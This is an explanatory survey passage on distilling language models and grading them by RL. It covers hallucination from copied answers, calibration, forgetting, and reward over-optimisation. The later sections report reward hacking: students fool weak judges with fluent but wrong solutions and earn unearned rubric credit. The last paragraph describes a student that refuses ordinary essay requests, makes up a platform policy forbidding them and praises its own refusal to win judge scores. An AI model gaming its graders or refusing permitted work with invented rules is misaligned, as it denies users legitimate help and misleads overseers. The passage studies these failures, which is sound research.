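A student probably needs less training to pick up the habit of answering without knowledge than to memorise the answers it copies. Kang and colleagues argue that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar examples, it can still lower its loss by learning what such answers tend to look like. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in which the correct options were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's choices came closer to an even split between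 B and C as the subject became less familiar. In the same way, a student that copies a birth date for every obscure person can learn to give a date whenever it is asked about one, without memorising any of the dates it copied.

In another experiment, on trivia, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model trained on these labels abstained more as new questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained on the true answers made more mistakes. A third model was trained with "I don't know" equally often but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. This is the best available evidence on copying a teacher's refusals. If a teacher's gaps in knowledge were unrelated to the student's, copying its refusals would have the same effect as the random labels. Real gaps overlap because obscure facts are hard for both models,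 so the harm should be smaller.

### False answers and calibration in distilled students

There is little direct evidence on distilled students. Gekhman and colleagues took their answers from a database, and Kang and colleagues' short-answer experiments used the correct answers to test questions, so neither trained a student on a teacher's text while varying how much of it the student already knew. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It tests released models, including four that DeepSeek trained with SFT on reasoning text from R1, and compares each with the model it started from on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

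| Starting model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Average accuracy fell for all four students, most for the smallest. This fits Schulman's prediction but doesn't confirm it. Reasoning models train mostly on mathematics, logic and code, where missing facts matter little, so the drop may instead come from the kind of disruption that also lowers the students' scores on other tasks the training didn't target. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false answers from missing ones. In 17.9% of one distilled student's wrong TriviaQA answers, the reasoning looped, sometimes without reaching any answer.

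Accuracy also fell in models trained without copying. Two of the three models trained by RL without SFT lost accuracy on both tests, and the third lost 20 points on TriviaQA. Four models trained with SFT and then RL all did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. These models differ in many other ways, and Yao and colleagues say a proper test would require training them under controlled conditions.

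*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that, on three hallucination tests, R1's students made untruthful statements more often than ordinary assistant models of the same size. This comparison is less informative because the students did not start from those assistant models, so some of the gap may come from assistant training that the students never had.

To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and defined its confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The distilled 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 student had a calibration error of 0.127, slightly above its starting model's 0.112. For Qwen3-14B, the error rose from 0.110 to 0.183. Yao and colleagues count that model as trained by SFT alone, although its developers say they also used on-policy distillation. Yao and colleagues also report that distillation partly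 erased the internal signs of uncertainty that a simple classifier can detect in a model. That claim needs checking, because nearly all of the classifier's published scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies.

Having the student write the text doesn't by itself fix calibration. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that on-policy distillation made students more accurate but severely overconfident. They attribute the overconfidence to the teacher having information that is available only during training. For example, a teacher that can see a worked solution has good reason to be sure of the answer, but a student that copies its certainty will later have to answer without the solution. This is the same mismatch Schulman described, except that the extra knowledge is in the teacher's prompt instead of its weights. To correct it, they have the student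 attempt each question several times and train it to state its actual success rate. They report that this improved calibration while keeping accuracy competitive.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes a different use of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes down how reliable its claims are before committing to an answer, and a stronger teacher's probabilities correct those ratings. The teacher may rate a claim as reliable because the teacher itself consistently gets it right, even if the student got it right by chance. Measuring the student's own success rate avoids this.

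### Reasoning, documents and filtering

Written-out reasoning helps when the student can work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and its answers were 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got 1. Reasoning will not produce a birth date that the model never learned, though it may help the model recall one that it did. Qwen3-32B answered 65.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly with its reasoning mode on and 61.1% with it off, using the same weights.

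A student's reasoning can also include doubt that its reply omits. One distilled student was asked who founded a group called the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning, it settled on Freddie Keppard, the name in the test's answer key, but wrote that it wasn't sure. Its reply named Fred Hager instead, without any hedge.

Retrieved documents can help or harm the student, depending on which model sees them. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues in which training on text written with the help of retrieved documents made a model less factual than training on text written without them. The documents probably added facts that the student didn't know. If the developer keeps the documents in the student's prompt during both training and use, the student's task is to read the documents, and Goldberg's argument doesn't apply. Kalai and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong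 grader still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

Another partial remedy is to sample several of the teacher's answers to each question. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that this reduced hallucination compared with using a single answer. The samples will disagree if the teacher is unsure, and the student can learn from the disagreement. But when the teacher knows the answer, the samples will agree, and the student learns nothing about whether it knows the answer itself.

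Filtering out facts the student does not know directly removes the mismatch between the copied answers and the student's knowledge. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this prevented nearly all of the decline between early stopping and 50 passes. Training on facts that the model got right with some prompts gave the highest accuracy, better than keeping only the best-known facts, as the table of their results shows. Meta also adjusted its fine-tuning examples for the Llama 3 models to fit what they had learned in pretraining.

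Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" did more than filtering can, because it also taught the model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. With early stopping, the model trained on the original answers got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The model trained on the relabelled set got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and abstained on about 41. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show a loss of 7 points. With a grader that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the total would rise from −14 to +14.

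Both remedies take a lot of computation, since Gekhman and colleagues had to sample more than 15 million answers to sort their questions. The sorting is also specific to one student, so a data set cleaned for one model may still contain many facts unknown to another. Long answers are harder to clean because a single biography mixes known and unknown facts, and someone would have to rewrite it to remove only the unknown ones.

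Grading avoids the rewriting. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, then applied RL with a reward model that predicted +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. After SFT alone, 47% of the facts stated in the biographies were true. RL raised this to 53% when the reward model was trained on graded answers written by GPT-3.5, and to 64% when it was trained on graded answers written by Llama 2 7B itself. With the latter reward model, RL raised the share for plot summaries from 45% to 80%. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two reward models to the same mismatch. GPT-3.5's answers contained many true facts that the reward model, itself built on Llama 2 7B, could not identify as true, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims.

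## Using the stronger model to grade whole answers

Kang and colleagues' reward model made the biographies more accurate. The student wrote every answer, and the reward model only gave each one a score. All grading works this way, which limits both how much it harms the student's other abilities and what it can teach.

### From grades to weight changes

Training repeats a short loop. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it samples each token at random, and the grader gives each answer a reward. The training program then converts the rewards into advantages, which show how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. In the simplest version, the advantage of answer $y_i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward:

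$$A_i=r_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j$$

Finally, the program changes the student's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i\,\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

This is the SFT loss, except that the student wrote the answers and each one is weighted by its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated student then writes a new group of answers, so the training text stays on-policy.

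Suppose the student makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and only the first reaches 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm of this kind, usually also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes them larger when successes are rare, but the student still learns nothing when all four attempts fail.

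Larger groups help when the student succeeds occasionally. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 96% chance of failing all four attempts in a group of four, but only a 53% chance of failing all 64 in a group of 64. A developer can also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. *SWE-growth* (2026), a method for training software engineering agents, begins with SFT on a teacher's demonstrations and then has the student attempt the tasks again. It uses a task for GRPO only if the new attempts include both successes and failures and the student still succeeds less often than the teacher.

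A grade for the whole answer applies to every token in it. In the student's earlier attempt at 17 × 24, the correct step "17 × 20 = 340" gets the same negative advantage as the faulty 58. Correct steps appear more often in successful answers, so training tends to favor them, but only after many attempts. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, and Thinking Machines point out that RL teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the answer is.

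### Preferences, scores, rubrics and critiques

A program can grade arithmetic by comparing the result with an answer key. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so a developer needs a judge to grade them. Two early papers showed that a language model could be that judge.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten short principles. In the first stage, an assistant answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it, often several times. The researchers then ran SFT on the final versions to produce the student. In the second stage, the student wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model acting as judge chose the one that better fit a principle. The researchers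 used these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a reward model for RL. The first stage reduced the exploration that RL had to do, because the student already wrote some harmless answers for the judge to prefer.

A reward model turns preferences between pairs into a score for any single answer. The usual training method assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

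$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

and adjusts the scores $r$ to fit the recorded choices. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points to winning 88%.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with training on human preferences. The students were the smallest models in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the judge was a large PaLM 2 model. The researchers asked the judge which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They then asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results, because the order can affect the judge's choice. Human raters preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to those of a student trained only by SFT 71% of the time. A student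 trained on human preferences was preferred to the SFT student 73% of the time, and raters preferred it and the RLAIF student equally often when comparing them directly. On prompts that tested harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF student's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the student trained on human preferences and 64% for the SFT student. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

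A reward model can become outdated during training, because it learned from answers by an earlier version of the student. Lee and colleagues therefore also had the judge score each new answer directly from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would give 7.4 before rescaling. Even when the judge was a small model, raters preferred this student's summaries to those of the SFT student in 74% of comparisons.

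The form of the question can change the grade. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that, for both human and AI annotators, separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same answers in 60% of comparisons.

Rubrics make a direct score more specific. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a list of weighted criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. The criteria cover essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras such as brevity, and common pitfalls. For example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining that the pain could be a heart attack, and 1 for being brief. The reward can simply be the share of points earned, so a brief answer that advises emergency care without explaining why gets 6/9, or 0.67.

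Partial credit can also help a student that never writes a fully correct answer. If four replies all fail to advise emergency care, a pass-or-fail judge would give each a zero, but this rubric could give them 0.44, 0.33, 0.11 and 0. The student can then learn from the differences between the scores, although training makes it more likely to write the best of the four replies, which is still inadequate.

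Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces rubric rewards to the judging systems that developers first built to replace human preference labels. Developers now also use rubrics where answer keys exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining answer checking with rubric scores did better than either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which checking only the final result would miss.

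Written critiques convey the most information. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reported that language models could already use critiques to improve their answers. SFT on the improved answers is a form of output matching, and it can teach the student new facts from the critique. If the judge writes a critique only to help it decide on a score, the student receives only the score. Lee and colleagues found that the judge's choices were consistently closer to people's when it explained its reasoning before choosing.

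### How far grades can move a student

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point. If $p_0$ is the starting student and $p$ the trained one, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible student under this objective has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use to compare RL with SFT:

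$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward.

Suppose a student gives right answers 20% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight on right answers starts at 0.20 and grows by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39, to 1.48. The weight on wrong answers stays at 0.80, so the optimal student is right 1.48/2.28 = 65% of the time. If the student starts at 0%, multiplying by 7.39 still gives 0%. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would make the first student right more than 99.9% of the time, but the second would still never be right.

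The formula also shows why grading tends to preserve a student's habits. It multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so a student that used one method for three quarters of its right answers would still use it for three quarters of them at the optimum. SFT on a teacher's solutions would instead push the student toward the teacher's methods and phrasing. But real training only approximates the optimum, and a method that happens to succeed early can crowd out others.

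*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a related result that holds without the penalty. Of all the distributions that give only right answers, the one with the lowest reverse KL from the starting student is the student's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. This KL is $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the student's starting success rate, so it is 1.6 for a success rate of 20%, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite for zero. The paper also proves that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest solution the model can represent, under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

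Rearranging the optimal-student formula gives a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. An answer's reward must equal $\beta\log(p^*/p_0)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression, with the current student in place of $p^*$, into the preference formula and trains the student to fit the judge's choices. The constant cancels because only the difference between two rewards matters. DPO takes less compute than RL, but it usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, which become off-policy as the student changes. Some developers repeat the process with new answers. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models scored answers numerically and the researchers paired the scored answers for successive rounds of DPO.

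Grading is of little practical use for teaching a student facts it doesn't know. The student can in principle produce any answer, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but finding the right one by chance can take too long. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a student guessing among them at random would need about that many attempts on average to get one right, whereas the teacher can state the date in a single sentence. Until the student guesses correctly, a grader can teach it only to avoid particular wrong dates or, if the rewards allow it, to abstain. Thinking Machines likewise conclude that RL can't teach new knowledge well. Grading is more useful for skills, because a student that sometimes solves a problem can learn to solve it reliably. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for instance, already solved some AIME problems when its RL training began.

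### Forgetting under grading and under copying

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL preserves other abilities by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by SFT and some by GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. For the SFT copies, they collected worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, and kept only those with the right final answer. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test.

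The RL students improved at the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere. The SFT students forgot much more for the same performance on the new tasks. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains for the SFT students came with large losses, perhaps because R1's long reasoning is so different from Qwen 2.5's usual writing. In chemistry, using students with 7 or 14 billion weights didn't improve SFT's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

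To find out what causes forgetting, the researchers took a small network that recognised both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. One SFT version had to label every even number 0 and every odd number 1, while the RL version could keep whichever correct label the network already tended to give. Across both methods, the forward KL from the original network to the trained one, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Several measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

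Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's outputs and used SFT to train a network on them. This network forgot less than the one trained by RL. SFT therefore caused the least forgetting when its target was close to the network's own behavior, but the calculation is possible only for a task this simple.

Another experiment found that RL causes less forgetting because the student trains on its own current text, not because it also learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry task, the researchers compared GRPO with a version that only raised the probability of right answers. This version, which amounts to SFT on the student's own correct answers with new answers at every step, preserved other abilities about as well as GRPO. An off-policy method that used both right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT.

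Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen students of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the students on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and RL used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two larger students. "Loss elsewhere" is the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss is a small improvement.

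| Student and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on target | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

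SFT improved the student's instruction following more than RL did, but it also reduced performance on other tasks more. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. Students trained with an older RL algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage calculation learned less in most cases but also forgot little.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on the student's own correct answers. When the student wrote all of them before training began, it still forgot a lot. When it wrote new ones at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts), it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the target task was at least as high as with SFT on the larger model's answers. They tested this on two Qwen students, for instruction following and general knowledge. SFT can therefore provide much of RL's protection against forgetting with less computation, because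 the student doesn't have to write new text at every step. The grader still matters because its grades determine which answers the student trains on.

The two papers differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. One Llama student moved further from its starting point after SFT on the larger model's MMLU answers than after SFT on its own answers, yet it forgot less.

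Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation in which the student's distribution has two humps, one for its old abilities and one that has to move to fit the new task. Training with forward KL, as in SFT, took probability from the old hump to cover the new target. Training with reverse KL, as in RL, moved the second hump and left the old one largely intact. But reverse KL also damaged the old hump when the new target was further away, and it did slightly more damage than forward KL when the distribution started with only one hump. RL's protection of old abilities therefore depends on the student already having something close to the behavior that the grader rewards.

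Part of RL's advantage may also come from changing the student less overall. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with both methods. RL produced small gains and small losses on other tasks, while both were larger with SFT. Learning rates complicate the comparison further. Every SFT run on a language model in *RL's Razor* used a rate of at least $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate that preserved most general abilities in Lin and colleagues' medical experiments. Chen and colleagues tested a lower rate for SFT on the student's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the student didn't reach the same score on the target task even with five times as many epochs.

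Both forgetting studies used RL with automatic checks of correctness. If a strong model gave the same grades, the effect on the student would be the same. But a model that makes systematic mistakes may reward the wrong behavior, a form of reward hacking.

### One strong model as demonstrator or grader

A developer with access to one strong model can have it either write answers for the student to copy or grade the answers the student writes. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They suspected that earlier work had made AI feedback look too good, because researchers often used GPT-3.5 to write the answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and GPT-4, a stronger model, to grade.

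The experiments used several base models, which had no assistant training, and about 46,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, followed by DPO on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the rest, generally raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers did as well or better for every base model, and results were similar with Anthropic's Claude as teacher and judge. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and graded the later ones, grading added little or nothing to SFT alone. This is surprising because GPT-4 also judged the final test, using the same instructions as in training, which should have favored students trained on its preferences.

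Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Copying the teacher brings the student close to the 80th percentile but cannot take it past the teacher. Grading favors the better choices among those the student already makes, few of which are as good as the teacher's. It could take the student past the teacher if the student sometimes made choices above the 80th percentile.

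One of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. They trained Llama 7B on pairs that included answers by the stronger Mistral 7B, and Mistral on pairs that included Llama's answers. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, and Mistral's fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. The base model mattered much more than which student wrote the answers.

The comparison also departs from pure grading because each pair contained one answer by the teacher and one by the student, so DPO could raise the probability of the teacher's text. The researchers chose this design because it worked better than comparing two student answers. They also used a fixed set of pairs, whereas an RL student writes new answers as it improves. The results don't conflict with the evidence on forgetting, because base models have few assistant skills to lose and the test measured only how well the students followed instructions.

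*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained small models to read several proposed solutions and produce a final answer. On the same school mathematics problems, SFT was slightly better than RL for a student with 0.5 billion weights, and RL was better for students with 1.5 and 3 billion. After training on five proposed solutions, RL students also handled ten better than SFT students did. The results by student size fit the view that the weakest students need demonstrations most, but the SFT teacher didn't grade the RL students' answers.

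*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) comes closer to separating the two roles. A large Qwen model wrote problem-solving strategies for a 4-billion-parameter student to copy and also made the preference judgments used to train a reward model. When the researchers had the small model write the strategies but kept the large one as judge, the average score on four mathematics tests fell only from 60.2 to 59.7. Most of the gain evidently didn't depend on copying the stronger model's strategies. Testing a strong demonstrator with a weak judge would show how much the gain depended on the stronger model's judgments.

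Using one model for both roles doesn't make the comparison entirely fair either, because a good solver isn't always a good demonstrator. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected 8,100 successful attempts at the same set of command-line tasks from each of several teachers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest solver among them, yet its attempts produced the best students at both sizes tested. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that comparisons of SFT and RL must state where the demonstrations come from. Otherwise, researchers may credit the training method with an effect that comes from better demonstrations.

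Grading doesn't necessarily save computation. Sharma and colleagues note that comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one, because the judge has to read both. The student also has to write many answers. Thinking Machines cite a result from Qwen's developers in which RL raised a distilled student's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and its GPQA score from 55.6% to 61.3%, using 17,920 GPU hours. Thinking Machines estimate that extending SFT far enough to reach a similar AIME score would take about as much computation.

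### Whether the grader must be larger

Lee and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with a judge the same size as the student. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT student 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was much larger. In the dialogue task, the judge was an exact copy of the starting student. Raters preferred the student trained on the judge's direct scores to the starting student 66% of the time.

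A grader that makes mistakes can still help, as long as its errors are random. Suppose it misjudges a fifth of all answers, so that right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the student that was right 20% of the time would be right 45% of the time at the optimum, compared with 65% under a perfect grader. If the grader were correct only half the time, right and wrong answers would earn the same average reward, and the student would learn nothing from it. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones, because the student can learn to exploit them.

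The task also matters. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) bases its training method on this gap. A program that can't write code can still run tests on it. But checking a birth date takes the same knowledge as stating it, unless the developer gives the grader the answer. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them, so a model that writes good answers won't necessarily grade them well.

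A good grading procedure can partly make up for a grader's smaller size. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer the question itself, criticise other answers using its own as a reference, and then choose between them. Students trained on its preferences improved substantially on standard tests. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) proposes training a weak model on a limited set of labelled preferences and then using it to label many more. It argues that the strongest models don't necessarily give much better feedback.

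Larger graders still have an advantage when the differences between answers are subtle. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and larger models picked the better answer more often. Reasoning before choosing also helped the larger models significantly. A developer needs a grader that can tell the student's better answers from its worse ones, and this gets harder as the student improves.

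## How a grader can damage the student

A grader that judges a student's answers accurately before training can still damage the student during training. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any kind that the grader scores too highly, even if that kind was too rare to show up when the developer tested the grader.

The formula for the optimal student under a KL penalty shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20% of a student's answers are right and earn 1 point, and nearly all of its wrong answers earn 0. One answer in a thousand is wrong but has a feature that makes the grader give it 2 points. A developer who checked the grader on 200 answers would have an 82% chance of seeing none of these. The table shows the optimal student as the developer weakens the penalty by lowering $\beta$.

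| $\beta$ | Right answers | Wrong answers that fool the grader | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2% | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 11% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 42% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.99 |

The average score keeps rising, while the share of right answers climbs to 78% and then collapses.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in real models. Human judgments cost too much to collect in the quantity they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. Its preferences served to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers then optimised a student against each small model and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though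 the small model's score was still climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained student and the starting one, the gold score under RL followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the experiments. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so a small change in $b$ matters a great deal. With $a$ at 1, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL of 20 to one of 106. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. Larger students gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

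Training on preferences without a separate reward model, as in DPO, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods and that correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

The safe amount of optimisation also depends on how much data trained the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

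$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Beyond that limit, the student risks learning the reward model's errors.

### Students trained against language-model judges

The same thing happens when the grader is an ordinary language model that reads each answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small students on school mathematics problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on the probability it assigned to the solution being correct. The table compares the judge's verdicts with an answer key on held-out problems, before and after 150 steps of RL.

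| Student | Judge | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

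When Wang used the answer key as the reward, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges' grading. The smaller student made no clear gain even with the answer key, but it didn't get much worse. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent worked solutions. In one, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

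The better a judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones at the start, the less the student eventually fooled it (a rank correlation of −0.69 across twelve pairings). In both comparisons Wang planned in advance, the student facing the larger gap in ability between judge and student fooled its judge sooner, though some researchers expect that gap to matter more than the judge's initial skill. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question.

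Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, on medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. The student earned points for meeting the criteria in a rubric, as judged by either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers measured how often all three models rejected the credit when the student had just begun to get it for a criterion. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders mistakenly accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied content as stated, or gave credit for the right topic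 without the required claim.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent judge. On hard medical questions, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240. The score from Sonnet then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak. Developers use weak graders anyway partly because they are cheaper. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

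### Whether reasoning protects a judge

An obvious way to improve a judge is to have it reason before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the independent check on the students. Every student trained on a judge that scored without reasoning eventually earned high scores from that judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, though this took longer with larger judges.

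Students trained on reasoning judges scored well with both. But the best-performing student, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on good habits, it claimed that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. After marking the end of its response, it added a note praising the refusal and made up a policy to support it. Reasoning made the judge harder to fool, so the student found a trick that also worked on stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The student scored 89.6% there on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5.

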